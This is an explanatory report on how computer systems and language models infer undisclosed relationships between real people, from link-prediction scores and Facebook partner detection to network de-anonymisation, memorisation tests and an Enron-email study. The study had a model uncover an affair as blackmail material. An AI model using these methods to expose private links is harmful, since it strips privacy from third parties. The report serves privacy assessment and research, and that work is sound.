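# Language models inferring undisclosed relationships between real people

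## What an inferred link is and how to describe a case

An inferred link is a relationship that a computer system concludes, from indirect evidence, exists between two identifiable people, whether or not it does. They might be relatives, romantic partners, colleagues, friends or members of the same group. An undisclosed link is a real relationship that the two people have not made known to the audience in question. A false link is one that does not exist or is of a different kind from the one the system states. Language models can produce inferred links by combining remarks from several unrelated pages and stating a relationship that appears on none of them.

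A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text it learns from, called its training data, includes a great deal of the public web. The context window is the text the model has available while it writes an answer. This consists of the question, the earlier conversation, and any documents or search results supplied with them. Mireshghallah and Li, in the position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (October 2025), put the window's growth at roughly 125-fold, from 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first GPT-4 to a million in GPT-4.1. A million tokens can hold years of a person's posts. An agent is a language model that can search, open pages and use tools over many steps, so it can find the evidence itself.

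Someone checking a link can read the evidence if it was in the context window, but usually can't trace an association the model learned in training to a specific document.

### Dana and Milo

In an invented case, Dana posts under a pseudonym about a partner's half-marathon in Ghent. The race's results page lists Milo, and a charity newsletter has a line thanking "Dana and Milo for the use of their garden". A system with all three texts might report that Dana and Milo are a couple.

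Two people could be a couple, housemates, or a brother and sister who inherited a house together, and leave the same traces. If they are siblings, Dana's partner could be someone else in the results.

The system has to link the pseudonymous account to Dana, which is de-anonymisation (finding the real person behind a record or account that carries no name). It has to treat the Milo who ran and the Milo with the garden as one person, which is entity resolution. It also has to read "their garden" as a couple's garden. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call a chain like this, in which each inference builds on the last, "proxy hopping", and warn that errors may compound. In their example, researchers inferred a type of movement from phone accelerometer readings, then an emotion from the movement. If each of the three steps in Dana and Milo's case had an 80% chance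 of being right, independently of the others, all three would be right only about half the time.

### Links, attributes and kinds of link

Researchers who study relationships treat them as a network, in which people are points and a line joins any two who have a link. In their textbook *Introduction to social network methods*, Hanneman and Riddle use two small tables to show how network data differ from ordinary data. One has a row for each of four people and columns for sex and age. The other lists the same four people down the side and along the top, and each cell records whether one of them reports liking another. In this second table, Bob reports liking Ted, but Ted does not report liking Bob.

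"Dana is married" is an attribute of one person and belongs in the first table, while "Dana is married to Milo" is a link and belongs in the second. A system can get the attribute right and the link wrong, since Dana may be married to somebody else. Good results on attributes are therefore weak evidence of how well a system infers links. A link also needs more description than an attribute, because it involves two names, a kind, and sometimes a direction, as with "manages" or "is the mother of".

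Most inferred links are of four kinds. Kinship links join relatives by birth, adoption or marriage. Romantic links join partners, spouses and people who are dating. Professional links join people through work, such as colleagues, a manager and an employee, or a lawyer and a client. Affiliation links join members of the same group, such as a club, congregation or party. These links give the least information about how two people deal with each other, since two members of a large union may never have met. They can still be revealing, because membership may indicate religion or politics, which EU law protects as special category data. Friendship doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds and should have its own label when a system reports it.

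The evidence for a link is often of a different type from the link itself. Borgatti, Mehra and colleagues (2009), in *Network Analysis in the Social Sciences*, sort ties into similarities, social relations, interactions and flows (of information or money, for example). Being in the same place, the same club or at the same event is a similarity. "Sibling of", "boss of" and "friend of" are social relations. Dana and Milo's garden is a shared place, but the system's answer is a social relation, so the system has added an assumption about what sharing a garden means. More evidence of the same type may not help. Borgatti and colleagues report that social scientists would not accept even an error-free record of who interacts with whom as a substitute for knowing who trusts whom. After a hundred more mentions of the garden, Dana and Milo could still be a couple, siblings or housemates.

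A link is undisclosed to a particular audience when the people involved haven't told that audience about it, whereas a secret link is one they take steps to hide. Dana and Milo may have told their families, the neighbours and the charity about their link but never mentioned it at Dana's office. The link is then undisclosed at the office, and the fact that everybody on their street knows does not settle whether Dana's employer should know.

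There has been little research on inferring attributes, and even less on inferring links. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the type of incident each addressed. About 77 papers (5.8%) addressed indirect attribute inference, in which a model deduces an attribute such as location or occupation from text that does not state it. About three (0.2%) addressed direct attribute aggregation, in which a model gathers facts already published in scattered places. About 92% addressed models regurgitating their training data or the exposure of users' chats.

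The scheme has no category for links, so these figures don't directly measure how many papers study them. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers and matched a human reader on 96% of a 50-paper check. With that error rate, the 5.8% is a fair estimate, but the 0.2% is little more precise than "hardly any". Both figures measure researchers' attention, not how often people come to harm.

### Why one person cannot keep a link private alone

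Either of the two people in a link can give it away, and so can a third person. In the invented case, the most revealing line came from whoever edits the charity's newsletter, and Dana's care with the pseudonym did nothing to prevent that.

This is generally called interdependent privacy, a term Biczók and Chia coined in 2013. Humbert and Huguenin, in the encyclopedia entry *Interdependent Privacy (IDP)*, define it as one person's actions or data having privacy implications for others. They give two root causes. The first is that some data features several people at once, such as a group photo or a post tagged "with Alice". The second is that people's characteristics correlate, so a relative's genome carries information about one's own, and a person's friends are a guide to that person's age or tastes. People also pass on what others have confided in them. Humbert and Huguenin describe a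 theory of communication in which the confidant becomes a "co-owner" of the information, with rules about who else may hear it, and breaking those rules leads to "boundary turbulence". The newsletter's editor is a kind of co-owner, though probably nobody discussed rules for sharing the information.

Address books are an everyday example. In *Addressing the Address Books' (Interdependent) Privacy Issues*, Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues studied the contact lists that people keep with online services. A contact card can have a "related persons" field, which states a link directly, and users often upload cards without their contacts' consent or awareness. Two surveys of about 460 users each found that individual cards rarely held a photo, a birthday or a home address. Although each user sees only their own small disclosure, the provider receives all of them, so the chance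 that it held such details about a given person was quite high.

In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) divide the ways in which our privacy depends on other people into ties, similarities and differences. In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about one person through that person's relationships with others. With an inferred link, the system first infers the tie itself and can then use it to infer other facts. Once a system infers that Dana and Milo are a couple, whatever Milo posts about money, illness or a planned move becomes evidence about Dana. If they are only housemates, the system will wrongly apply all of it to Dana.

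Consent has the same difficulty. Dana can agree to let a model read Dana's messages, but can't agree for Milo, who is in half of them. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice this problem. Each of its 97 short scenarios has a primary subject and at least one secondary subject, another person whom the data exposes. Eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families answered questions about the scenarios. Six scored above 90% at recognising that several people co-owned the data, but seven scored below 74% at naming the secondary subjects, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate.

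The high score may overstate how well the models infer co-ownership, because the right answer was "yes" in every scenario and a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. Naming the other people is a harder and more useful test. The models tested are also well behind the current best, which may not share this weakness and would need to be checked for it.

### Contextual integrity

Dana and Milo may have a complaint even though every piece of evidence was public. The best-known explanation is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Nissenbaum (2004) proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. On this view, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, rather than secrecy or personal control, and what is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to know the diagnosis but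 does not expect the doctor to tell an employer.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things to specify before judging a flow of information: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes (for example, in confidence, with consent, or because the law requires it). For the newsletter, the subjects are Dana and Milo, the sender is the charity, the recipients are its supporters, the information is who lent a garden, and the condition is perhaps that the hosts were happy to be thanked publicly. If a manager at Dana's office asks an agent, "Who does Dana live with?", the sender, the recipient and the type of information all change, and nobody has agreed to the new terms, so the flow counts as a violation on its face. Nissenbaum then adds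 a second stage, which can still justify a new flow after weighing the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

Inference also raises the question of which norms apply to a conclusion that no one shared. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later, a guest at a party greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone exposes the guest, but anyone who hears both knows he is a murderer. Nissenbaum rejects the common assumption among companies that if they hold data legitimately, they may treat what they infer from it under the same terms. If the norms let a company learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, the company still violates them by inferring it from the user's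 friends. By the same reasoning, a model may be permitted to read about a garden without being permitted to announce a romance it infers from what it read.

Critics doubt that contextual integrity is enough here. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), for example, objects that it cannot explain violations that arise from inferred data, and that a theory built on norms cannot fault a harmful practice once it has become normal. The first objection seems weaker for links between people, because norms about who may tell whom that two people are together are much older than computers and apply however the teller found out. The second is harder to answer. If people get used to looking up every new date or tenant with an agent, the theory's starting presumption shifts too, and any criticism of the practice then depends on Nissenbaum's second stage, which calls for judgement.

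*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that neither the law nor a survey of users' preferences is a reliable record of a society's norms. An assessor will so often have to argue for a norm, and should write the argument down.

### The questions that describe a case

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies contextual integrity to the memory of AI systems, argues that an assessment of privacy harm must cover both the collection of information and any later transfers, inferences and uses that cross from one setting to another. A case description can capture most of this by answering five questions.

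| Question | What to record | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | The person or organisation, their position towards the two people, and their purpose | A manager at Dana's office, out of curiosity |
| About whom? | Both people, and the exact kind of link | Dana and Milo, private individuals; a romantic link |
| From which text? | Each source, with its author, date and original audience | Dana's pseudonymous posts, the organiser's results page, the charity's newsletter |
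| How many pairs does the system examine? | Every pair it compares, including those it does not report | Dana with each of 2,000 finishers: 2,000 pairs |
| Who sees the answer? | The first recipient and anyone likely to receive it next | The manager, then possibly the whole office |

People describing a case tend to leave out the number of pairs compared, although each pair is another chance to be wrong. Comparing Dana with 2,000 finishers makes 2,000 pairs, while comparing all 2,000 finishers with each other makes 1,999,000.

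Three measures describe how often a system is wrong. If a system examines 1,000 pairs, of which 20 have a link, it might report 25 links, of which 15 are true. Its precision, the share of reported links that are true, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of true links that it finds, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of unlinked pairs that it wrongly reports as linked, is 10 out of 980, or about 1%. A vendor could accurately advertise a false-positive rate of about 1% even though 40% of its reported links were false. These figures differ so much because the base rate, the share of all pairs that have a link, is only 2%.

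All three numbers depend on the cut-off chosen for declaring a relationship. Engelmann and Nissenbaum give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 80%, which counts as a relationship if the cut-off is 79% but not if it is 81%. The numbers also depend on how the claim is worded. If Dana and Milo turn out to be brother and sister, "they are a couple" counts as a false link and "they are close in some way" as a true one, so an assessor needs to specify the kind of link before counting.

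## What could be inferred before language models

Researchers were predicting undisclosed links well before language models existed, mostly from contact lists, call logs and location data. Their results give assessors a baseline for judging how much risk a language model adds. If a simple score computed from a company's contact data already shows that two people are close, removing the language model won't protect them. The risk comes from the language model if no older method could have found the link in the same material.

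### Counting shared contacts

Link prediction uses the recorded connections in a network to estimate which unobserved ones exist. Social networks have long used it to suggest friends. The simplest method counts the contacts two people share, known as their common neighbours, because people with many of the same friends often know each other.

The raw count of shared contacts favours people with long contact lists. Two people with 1,000 contacts each may share ten by chance, while two people with 15 contacts each who share ten almost certainly belong to the same social circle. The Jaccard measure corrects for this by dividing the number of shared contacts by the number of distinct contacts the two people have in total. The first pair scores 10 out of 1,990, or 0.5%, and the second scores 10 out of 20, or 50%.

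Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar proposed a different correction in 2003, based on how many contacts each shared contact has:

score(x, y) = the sum, over every contact u that x and y share, of 1 / ln(number of contacts u has)

Suppose Dana and Milo share three contacts, who have 3, 10 and 500 contacts of their own. They add 0.91, 0.43 and 0.16 to the score, for a total of about 1.5. The person with three contacts adds the most because someone who knows only three people, two of them Dana and Milo, probably knows both through the same small circle. The person with 500 contacts could be a local politician who has never introduced them. The score is not a probability, and it does not indicate the kind of link.

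Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, compared several of these scores on data from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adamic–Adar reached 0.835 and Jaccard 0.851. Another method starts at one person, follows contacts at random for up to four steps and estimates how often it would arrive at the other person. It reached 0.924, so the network beyond the shared contacts also helps predict links.

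Two people who hide their link usually leave the rest of their contacts visible, and those contacts can reveal it. In *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that in a network from the music site LastFM, pairs with a hidden link were on average 2.5 steps apart through other people, against 5.6 steps for pairs with no link. Changing the published network can weaken this signal, but it makes the data somewhat less useful.

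### Picking out a partner

The number of friends two people share is a poor guide to whether they are partners. The people who share most of a person's friends tend to be colleagues or old classmates, because many people in an office or a year group know each other. Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, looked instead at whether the shared friends know one another. A partner often gets to know someone's colleagues, relatives and school friends, who may not know one another.

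They called their measure dispersion. The dispersion between Dana and one of Dana's friends is the number of pairs of their shared friends who are not friends with each other and have no mutual friend in Dana's network apart from Dana and the friend being tested. Dividing it by the number of shared friends gives normalised dispersion.

Suppose Dana shares ten friends with a colleague, all from the same office and all friends with one another. Every pair of those friends counts as 0, so the dispersion is 0. Dana shares only four friends with Milo: a workmate, a cousin, a neighbour and a former classmate, who are not connected to each other directly or through Dana's other friends. Each of their six pairs counts as 1, so the dispersion is 6, and dividing by the four shared friends gives a normalised dispersion of 1.5. Dispersion would therefore rank Milo above the colleague, whereas a count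 of shared friends would do the reverse.

Backstrom and Kleinberg tested the measure on about 1.3 million Facebook users who were at least 20, had between 50 and 2,000 friends, and named a partner in their profile. They hid the partner's identity and checked whether the top-ranked friend was the partner. Ranking friends by the number of shared friends was right 24.7% of the time, and ranking them by normalised dispersion was right 48.0% of the time. A refined version, which repeats the calculation and gives more weight to shared friends who score highly, reached 50.6%. Picking a friend at random would have been right at most 2% of the time.

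The refined measure identified 60.7% of spouses but only 34.4% of the partners of people who were "in a relationship". A couple's friends take time to become connected in this way. For unmarried couples who had reported their relationship less than a year earlier, the profile the user had viewed most was a better clue. Combining 120 measures of network structure and activity, including messages, photos and profile views, raised the overall success rate to 70.5%. An outsider could not have matched that, because only Facebook can see who views whose profile.

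Many of the people wrongly ranked first were relatives. Among married users, the top-ranked friend was the spouse 60.7% of the time and either the spouse or a family member 75.8% of the time. A high score for Dana and Milo could therefore mean that they are a couple or that they are brother and sister.

A more serious limitation is that everyone in the main test had a partner. Backstrom and Kleinberg also tried to predict whether a person had a partner at all, using about 129,000 users, 40% of them single. Always answering "yes" would have been right 59.8% of the time. Predictions from the network measures were right 61.6% of the time, and predictions from age, gender, country and time on the site were right 67.9% of the time. Single people also have friends who know people from several parts of their lives, so the measure will produce a "partner" for them too. If it found 50.6% of the partners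 who existed in this sample, only about 30% of its answers for the whole sample would be right.

### Places, phone calls and public records

People can leave evidence of a social link without any recorded contact. David Crandall and colleagues (2010) compared the times and places of photos on Flickr with the site's contact lists. According to the summary in *Group Colocation Behavior in Technological Social Networks*, even a few occasions on which two users took photos in the same place at about the same time strongly predicted a link. Cornell University's announcement of the study put the number of occasions as low as three, at different times and places. Neither person had to appear in any photo.

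Repeated coincidences are persuasive because they are unlikely to happen by chance. If two strangers had a one in 1,000 chance of coinciding on each of three independent occasions, their chance of coinciding all three times would be one in a billion. But a million users make about 500 billion pairs, so around 500 pairs of strangers would still coincide all three times. Real coincidences are also seldom independent, because tourists follow the same routes and fans of one band go to the same concerts. According to Gizmodo, Crandall himself warned that thousands of strangers upload photos from the same big events, and that correcting for this remained a challenge.

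Phone records show direct contact, and sometimes a good deal about its nature. Telephone metadata records who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. A single call means little, but a call every night at eleven suggests a different relationship from a call every weekday at nine. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) concluded that such metadata "trivially gives rise to location, relationship, and sensitive inferences", as quoted in Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2016), they called their dataset small and unrepresentative, and said that future work should check its inferences against fuller records than the Facebook data they had used. Their study is good evidence that these inferences are possible, but weaker evidence of how often they would be right across a country's population.

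Public records sometimes state a relationship outright. A marriage record names both spouses, and a birth record usually names at least one parent, so anyone who can combine the two can connect relatives who have never mentioned each other online.

People-search sites sell profiles that combine public records with commercial data. A typical profile lists a person's past addresses, "possible relatives" and "possible associates". A shared surname or address can be enough to put someone on the list, so two tenants who rented the same flat a year apart may appear as associates. A language model agent that opens such a page and repeats an entry has copied someone else's inference. An assessor who finds such a page among the agent's sources should treat the entry as a lead to check, and shouldn't count a second site with the same entry as independent confirmation unless it used different records.

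### Friendship from Instagram posts

*Everything About You* (Rahman and Backes, 2020) came closest to what a language model now does, because it used what people posted as well as whom they knew. Rahman and Backes collected about 23 million public Instagram posts from users in Los Angeles and New York in 2016. They counted two users as friends if each visibly declared the other a friend on the site. For each type of evidence, they trained a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones) to tell pairs of friends from pairs of strangers.

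| Evidence | What the classifier compared | AUC, Los Angeles | AUC, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | Hashtags in common, with rare ones counting most | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Text | Similarity of the words in two users' captions | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Locations | Patterns in the places each user visited | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Network | Each user's position among the known friendships | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Images | Types of scene in each user's photos | 0.59 | 0.64 |
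| All five | A weighted average of the five results | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Text and hashtags predicted friendships better than either locations or the friendship network. Like Adamic–Adar, the hashtag method gives more weight to rare things two people share, because a tag that only a handful of people use may be the name of a private club or a joke among friends. The method needs such a tag, however, and only about 31% of the friend pairs had enough hashtag data for the test.

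The image result is low partly because Rahman and Backes chose not to use face recognition. They assumed that people hiding a friendship would avoid posting pictures of each other, so they compared types of scene instead. Similar scenes are weak evidence of friendship, since two strangers may both photograph beaches.

Weak evidence became much stronger when combined. In Los Angeles, inference scored 0.77 from locations alone, 0.75 from the network alone and 0.91 from both. Using text, locations and the network worked as well as using all five sources. Posting less gave little protection. In a test that used text, hashtags and images, deleting half of the posts at random lowered performance only slightly.

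The text classifier weighted each word by its rarity and compared the resulting lists, without interpreting sentences. Rahman and Backes first discarded every word that more than 100 users had used, which would almost certainly have removed "sister", "husband" and "boss". A caption that named the relationship would therefore have lost its most useful word. The remaining words could show that two people talked about the same unusual things, but not how they knew each other.

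There are two more reasons to be cautious about these scores. First, the tests used equal numbers of friends and strangers, whereas only about one possible pair in 3,000 in the Los Angeles data were friends. Precision depends on that proportion but AUC doesn't, so an AUC of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of the reported friendships would be true. Second, people had openly declared the friendships used in the tests. Rahman and Backes would have preferred to test hidden friendships, but couldn't get a reliable list. People with something to hide may also avoid shared hashtags and locations, which would make their friendships harder to find.

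### Putting names back on a network

Companies and researchers often remove the names from a network before they share it. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) showed that the pattern of connections can be enough to restore many of the names. An attacker who does this doesn't have to infer the links, because the data already records them. Some of these links are very sensitive. The paper mentions one published network that maps the sexual relationships of almost 1,000 students at an unnamed American high school.

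Their method compares the anonymous network with a second, named network that includes some of the same people. It starts with a few "seeds", people the attacker has already identified in both. For each unmatched person in one network, the algorithm looks for the person in the other who shares the most already matched contacts, with a correction for people who have very many contacts. It accepts the best candidate only if they score well above the runner-up and a search in the opposite direction leads back to the original person. Each new match helps to identify others, so the matches spread outwards from the seeds. With too few seeds, the process stops after a few dozen people. In trials on networks of more than 100,000 people, the minimum needed to avoid this was mostly between 15 and 45 seeds.

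In the main experiment, Narayanan and Shmatikov used 150 seeds to match 3.3 million Flickr users with an anonymous copy of a 224,000-user Twitter network. They checked the results against about 27,000 people whose accounts they had paired by username or real name. The algorithm identified 30.8% of them correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and left 57% unmatched. These percentages are weighted toward people with many connections.

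Narayanan and Shmatikov describe this as a 12% error rate, which *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) calls relatively low. But that rate counts everyone the algorithm left unmatched as a success. About 28% of the matches it made were wrong. Links are less reliable still, because the people at both ends must be matched correctly. If errors at the two ends were independent, only about half of the newly named links would join the right two people. Still, 41% of the wrong matches were to a direct contact of the right person.

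The method works much better when the two networks are nearly identical. In the winter of 2010–11, the competition site Kaggle ran a contest to improve link prediction. The organisers released a large network without names and asked entrants which of 8,960 further pairs were connected (half were). During the contest, it came out that the network was from Flickr. Narayanan and colleagues collected their own copy of Flickr's connections, matched it to the anonymous network starting from ten seeds they had found by eye, and looked up the answers.

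This time 97.8% of their matches for people in the test were correct. They could look up 64.7% of the pairs, and in 95.2% of those they had identified both people correctly, close to what would be expected if each match independently had a 97.8% chance of being correct. The two copies of Flickr were made only about six months apart and were almost the same, whereas less than 15% of relationships overlapped for people on both Flickr and Twitter. An assessor therefore shouldn't apply the accuracy from one setting to the other.

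Narayanan and colleagues used ordinary link prediction for the pairs they couldn't resolve by matching, and won with an AUC of 0.981. The runners-up reached 0.969 by link prediction alone, combining 94 measures of the network's structure. So de-anonymisation gave only slightly better results than good link prediction. The pairs hardest to de-anonymise were also the hardest to predict, probably because the people in them had few connections. Having few recorded contacts gave people some protection from both methods, but it doesn't protect them from a system that can read a sentence about them.

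De-anonymisation can also connect different kinds of data. *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* cites work in which researchers used a social network to identify the people behind anonymous location records. A dataset without names or relationships can therefore still expose links between people if someone with a contact list can work out whose movements it records.

### What each method needed as input

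An assessor can often rule a method in or out by checking who holds the data it requires.

| Method | Input | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-contact scores | Both people's contacts, and for Adamic–Adar the number of contacts each shared contact has | The network's operator, or anyone if the lists are public |
| Dispersion | All of one person's friends, the links among them, and the knowledge that a partner exists | The operator, or someone able to see all of those friend lists |
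| Shared places | Times and locations for both people | Photo and map services, or anyone if the posts are public |
| Phone records | A log of who called whom and when | Phone companies and those they share records with |
| Public records and people-search lists | Names joined to marriages, births or addresses | Record offices and data companies, then their users |
| Instagram classifiers | Around 800 posts per person in Los Angeles, and thousands of known friend pairs for training | The operator, or anyone able to collect public posts in bulk |
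| Network matching | An anonymous network, an overlapping named one, and some seeds | Anyone who receives "anonymised" data and can obtain a second network |

Most of these inputs are structured data, in which each entry has a fixed meaning, such as "A called B at 21:04". Somebody had to record the contacts, calls or places in that form first. The Instagram work was a partial exception because it used captions, which are free text. But it turned them into word counts and produced a single score for "friends", so it could not have reported that Milo was Dana's brother. None of the network methods could have used the charity's newsletter until somebody had read the line about the garden and entered Dana and Milo as a pair.

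## Tracing how a model reached a link

A language model could conclude that Dana and Milo are a couple from the newsletter's line about the garden, but it could also reach that conclusion without seeing the newsletter. A model can arrive at a link in four ways. It may recall a link stated in a training document, combine facts it learned from separate documents, read the evidence in material supplied with the question, or find the evidence by searching the web.

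How a model reached a link determines where the evidence is and how the link could be removed. If an agent drew the link from a newsletter it found online, taking the page down may be enough. That would not remove a link the model had already learned, which would be stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An assessor should start by finding out what the system had available when it answered. If it had no documents and no search tool, it either used what it had learned in training or made the link up.

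### Recalling a link from training text

Suppose a local paper announced that Dana had married Milo, and the page ended up in a model's training data. Training on that page adjusts the weights to make its wording more likely. After enough repetitions, "Milo" becomes a likely continuation of "Dana's spouse is", but the weights contain no entry for Dana that anyone could inspect.

A confident answer doesn't show that a model learned the relationship, because it can complete the sentence with a name for anybody. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a test meant to tell learned facts from guesses. It has more than 5,000 sentence templates for 243 kinds of fact about people, such as "spouse", taken from the public database Wikidata. The test compares a true sentence with 100 false ones of the same form. For Dana, the sentences might include "Dana's spouse is Milo" and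 "Dana's spouse is Piotr".

The comparison uses the probability that the model gives to each word. Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so the test adds up their logarithms instead and reverses the sign:

NLL = − the sum, over every word in the sentence, of ln(probability of that word, given the words before it)

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and a lower figure means a more likely sentence. Comparing these figures directly would be misleading, because "Milo" might be likely simply as a common name, or one that often goes with names like Dana. Staufer therefore repeats each sentence with scrambled versions of the person's name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The full formula also includes a term for an unspecified person, but at the setting Staufer used, that term cancels out and leaves:

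score = average NLL with the scrambled names − NLL with the real name

Suppose the sentence about Milo has an NLL of 12 with Dana's name and an average of 18 with the scrambled names, which gives a score of 6. If the figures for Piotr are 17 and 18, his score is 1. If none of the 100 false names scores above 6, Milo ranks first and the fact counts as memorised. Milo would rank first by chance about 1% of the time.

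Staufer ran the test on 15 models and 200 people with Wikidata entries, half of them prominent on the web and half much less so. Each fact appeared in eleven wordings, and it counted as memorised only if the true value consistently came first. By this strict measure, LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. All the models did better on the well-known people.

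Larger models generally memorised more, but only up to a point. For the less prominent group, the rate rose from 4.4% in the smallest model to 18.7% in the largest, LLaMA 3.1-70B, but a much smaller model in the same family had a higher rate. The margin by which true values beat false ones kept growing with model size, so the largest models had learned facts more strongly, but not necessarily more of them.

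The strict count may understate the privacy risk, since someone can try several wordings. When Staufer counted a fact as memorised if at least one wording worked, the rate for well-known people in LLaMA 3.1-8B rose above 80%.

This is only indirect evidence about links. The 200-person test covered occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship, but not "spouse" or any other relationship. Even the less prominent people in the test had Wikidata entries, which Dana and Milo would not have.

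*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on more ordinary people, 30 computer science researchers who had agreed to take part. The models were asked for facts about each person, given only a name and main affiliation, and had no web search. DeepSeek V3 never refused and gave about three facts per person, none of them correct. GPT-4o refused 10% of the time and also got nothing right. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the time, and only 6.7% of the facts it gave were correct. Newer models may have learned more, but most people leave less public text than published researchers do. If a model gives a link from memory for someone as obscure as Dana, the link is more likely to be made up than recalled from training data.

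A model that recalls a link should produce it without documents or search, and give the same link in fresh conversations and under different wordings. The link should also disappear when the assessor changes the person's name slightly. If the model names a spouse for an invented "Danna" just as readily, it is guessing. If a link passes these checks, the model has learned it, but it may still be false. The wedding announcement may have been about a different Dana, or the couple may have divorced since.

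### Combining facts from separate training documents

Suppose that no training document mentions Dana and Milo together. One page gives Dana's address as the Old Mill, and an unrelated page gives the same address for Milo. A model that combined the two pages could conclude that Dana and Milo live together. Nobody could have predicted this by searching the training data for pages with both names.

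Researchers study this ability with two-step questions. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up couples and birthplaces so that the models couldn't have seen the answers. For example, a model learned from one text that Russ's spouse is Hay and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then had to say where Russ's spouse was born.

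They trained four models on 693 such sets of facts, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined answer, as examples of how to combine the facts. The other 243 sets were the test. The models learned the separate facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out their reasoning first, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Two changes to the training, meant to help the models take the steps in order, made no real difference.

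Balesni and colleagues suggest that models struggle with the connecting name, "Hay", because training on the first fact teaches them to produce it as an answer, while in the second step they must use it to look up another fact. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model can then read it like any other word in the text.

Models sometimes beat chance without writing anything down before answering. They did so when the two facts had been in the same training document, when both were in the question, and when one was invented and the other was something they had already learned. For example, researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of these questions correctly. It had learned only about 65% of the real-world facts involved,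 so it couldn't have scored much above 65%.

Later models are much better at this. In tests from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions about known facts without written reasoning, whereas GPT-4 answered fewer than 10% of the two-step ones. A typical question required adding an element's atomic number to 1900 and naming a Nobel Prize winner from that year. Gemini's 60% score depended on adding meaningless filler after the question, in this case counting to 300, and fell to 46% without it.

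None of these results measures how often a model would connect two obscure people. Gemini combined facts that appear on thousands of pages, and a model can only combine facts it has learned. If the probability that a model had learned each of two facts were 22.4%, as Staufer found for less prominent people, and the two were independent, it would have learned both only 5% of the time.

The invented facts are closer to Dana and Milo's case in obscurity, and the models failed on them. But the models had learned those facts in a short extra round of training, as questions and answers in dozens of wordings. Learning from a single line on one page among billions is different, and it isn't clear whether failure in one setting predicts failure in the other.

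The test questions ran from a person to a spouse to a city, but to connect Dana with Milo, a model has to go from Dana to the Old Mill and then backwards from the Old Mill to Milo. Models often can't reverse a fact like this. A model that has learned "Milo lives at the Old Mill" may be unable to answer "Who lives at the Old Mill?" Researchers call this the reversal curse, and Balesni and colleagues arranged their shared documents to avoid it.

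A link between a private person and a public one may be easier for a model to infer. If the model already knows who runs a company, the only obscure fact it needs is that Dana works there. It can then name the person at the top of Dana's chain of command. This resembles the Scala question, which a small model could sometimes answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which removes the obstacle that Balesni and colleagues found. The main limit for those models is probably whether they learned both facts.

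Written reasoning also gives the clearest sign that a model combined separate facts, because the detail connecting the two people, such as "both live at the Old Mill", should appear in it. The assessor can then turn search off and ask for each person's address separately. If the model can't give either address, it probably recalled the whole link or guessed it. The written reasoning isn't conclusive, though, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

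### Reading a supplied collection

A model infers a relationship far more easily when the relevant text is in its context window, where it doesn't need to have learned anything about the people beforehand. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 open models by giving them a short text that stated two relationships among three people or things, then asking about a third relationship that followed from them. The larger models answered reliably in most settings, even with unfamiliar names.

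Real correspondence is longer and much less orderly. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether criminals who had broken into a computer could use a model to find blackmail material. They used about half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal correspondence became public after it collapsed. They divided the emails into 150 overlapping sets, each containing everything one employee had sent or received. They gave each set to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and asked it to describe the people that employee corresponded with.

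For one employee, the model described a wife and an affair with a coworker, though the request had not mentioned affairs. Affectionate messages and talk of groceries and errands pointed to the marriage, while flirtatious messages, secret meetings and arrangements for breakfast and lifts to work pointed to the affair. Carlini and colleagues say that the answer was correct and that the model needed all of the employee's emails at once to reach it. The second claim is plausible because flirtatious messages between colleagues are evidence of an affair only if other messages show that one of them has a partner.

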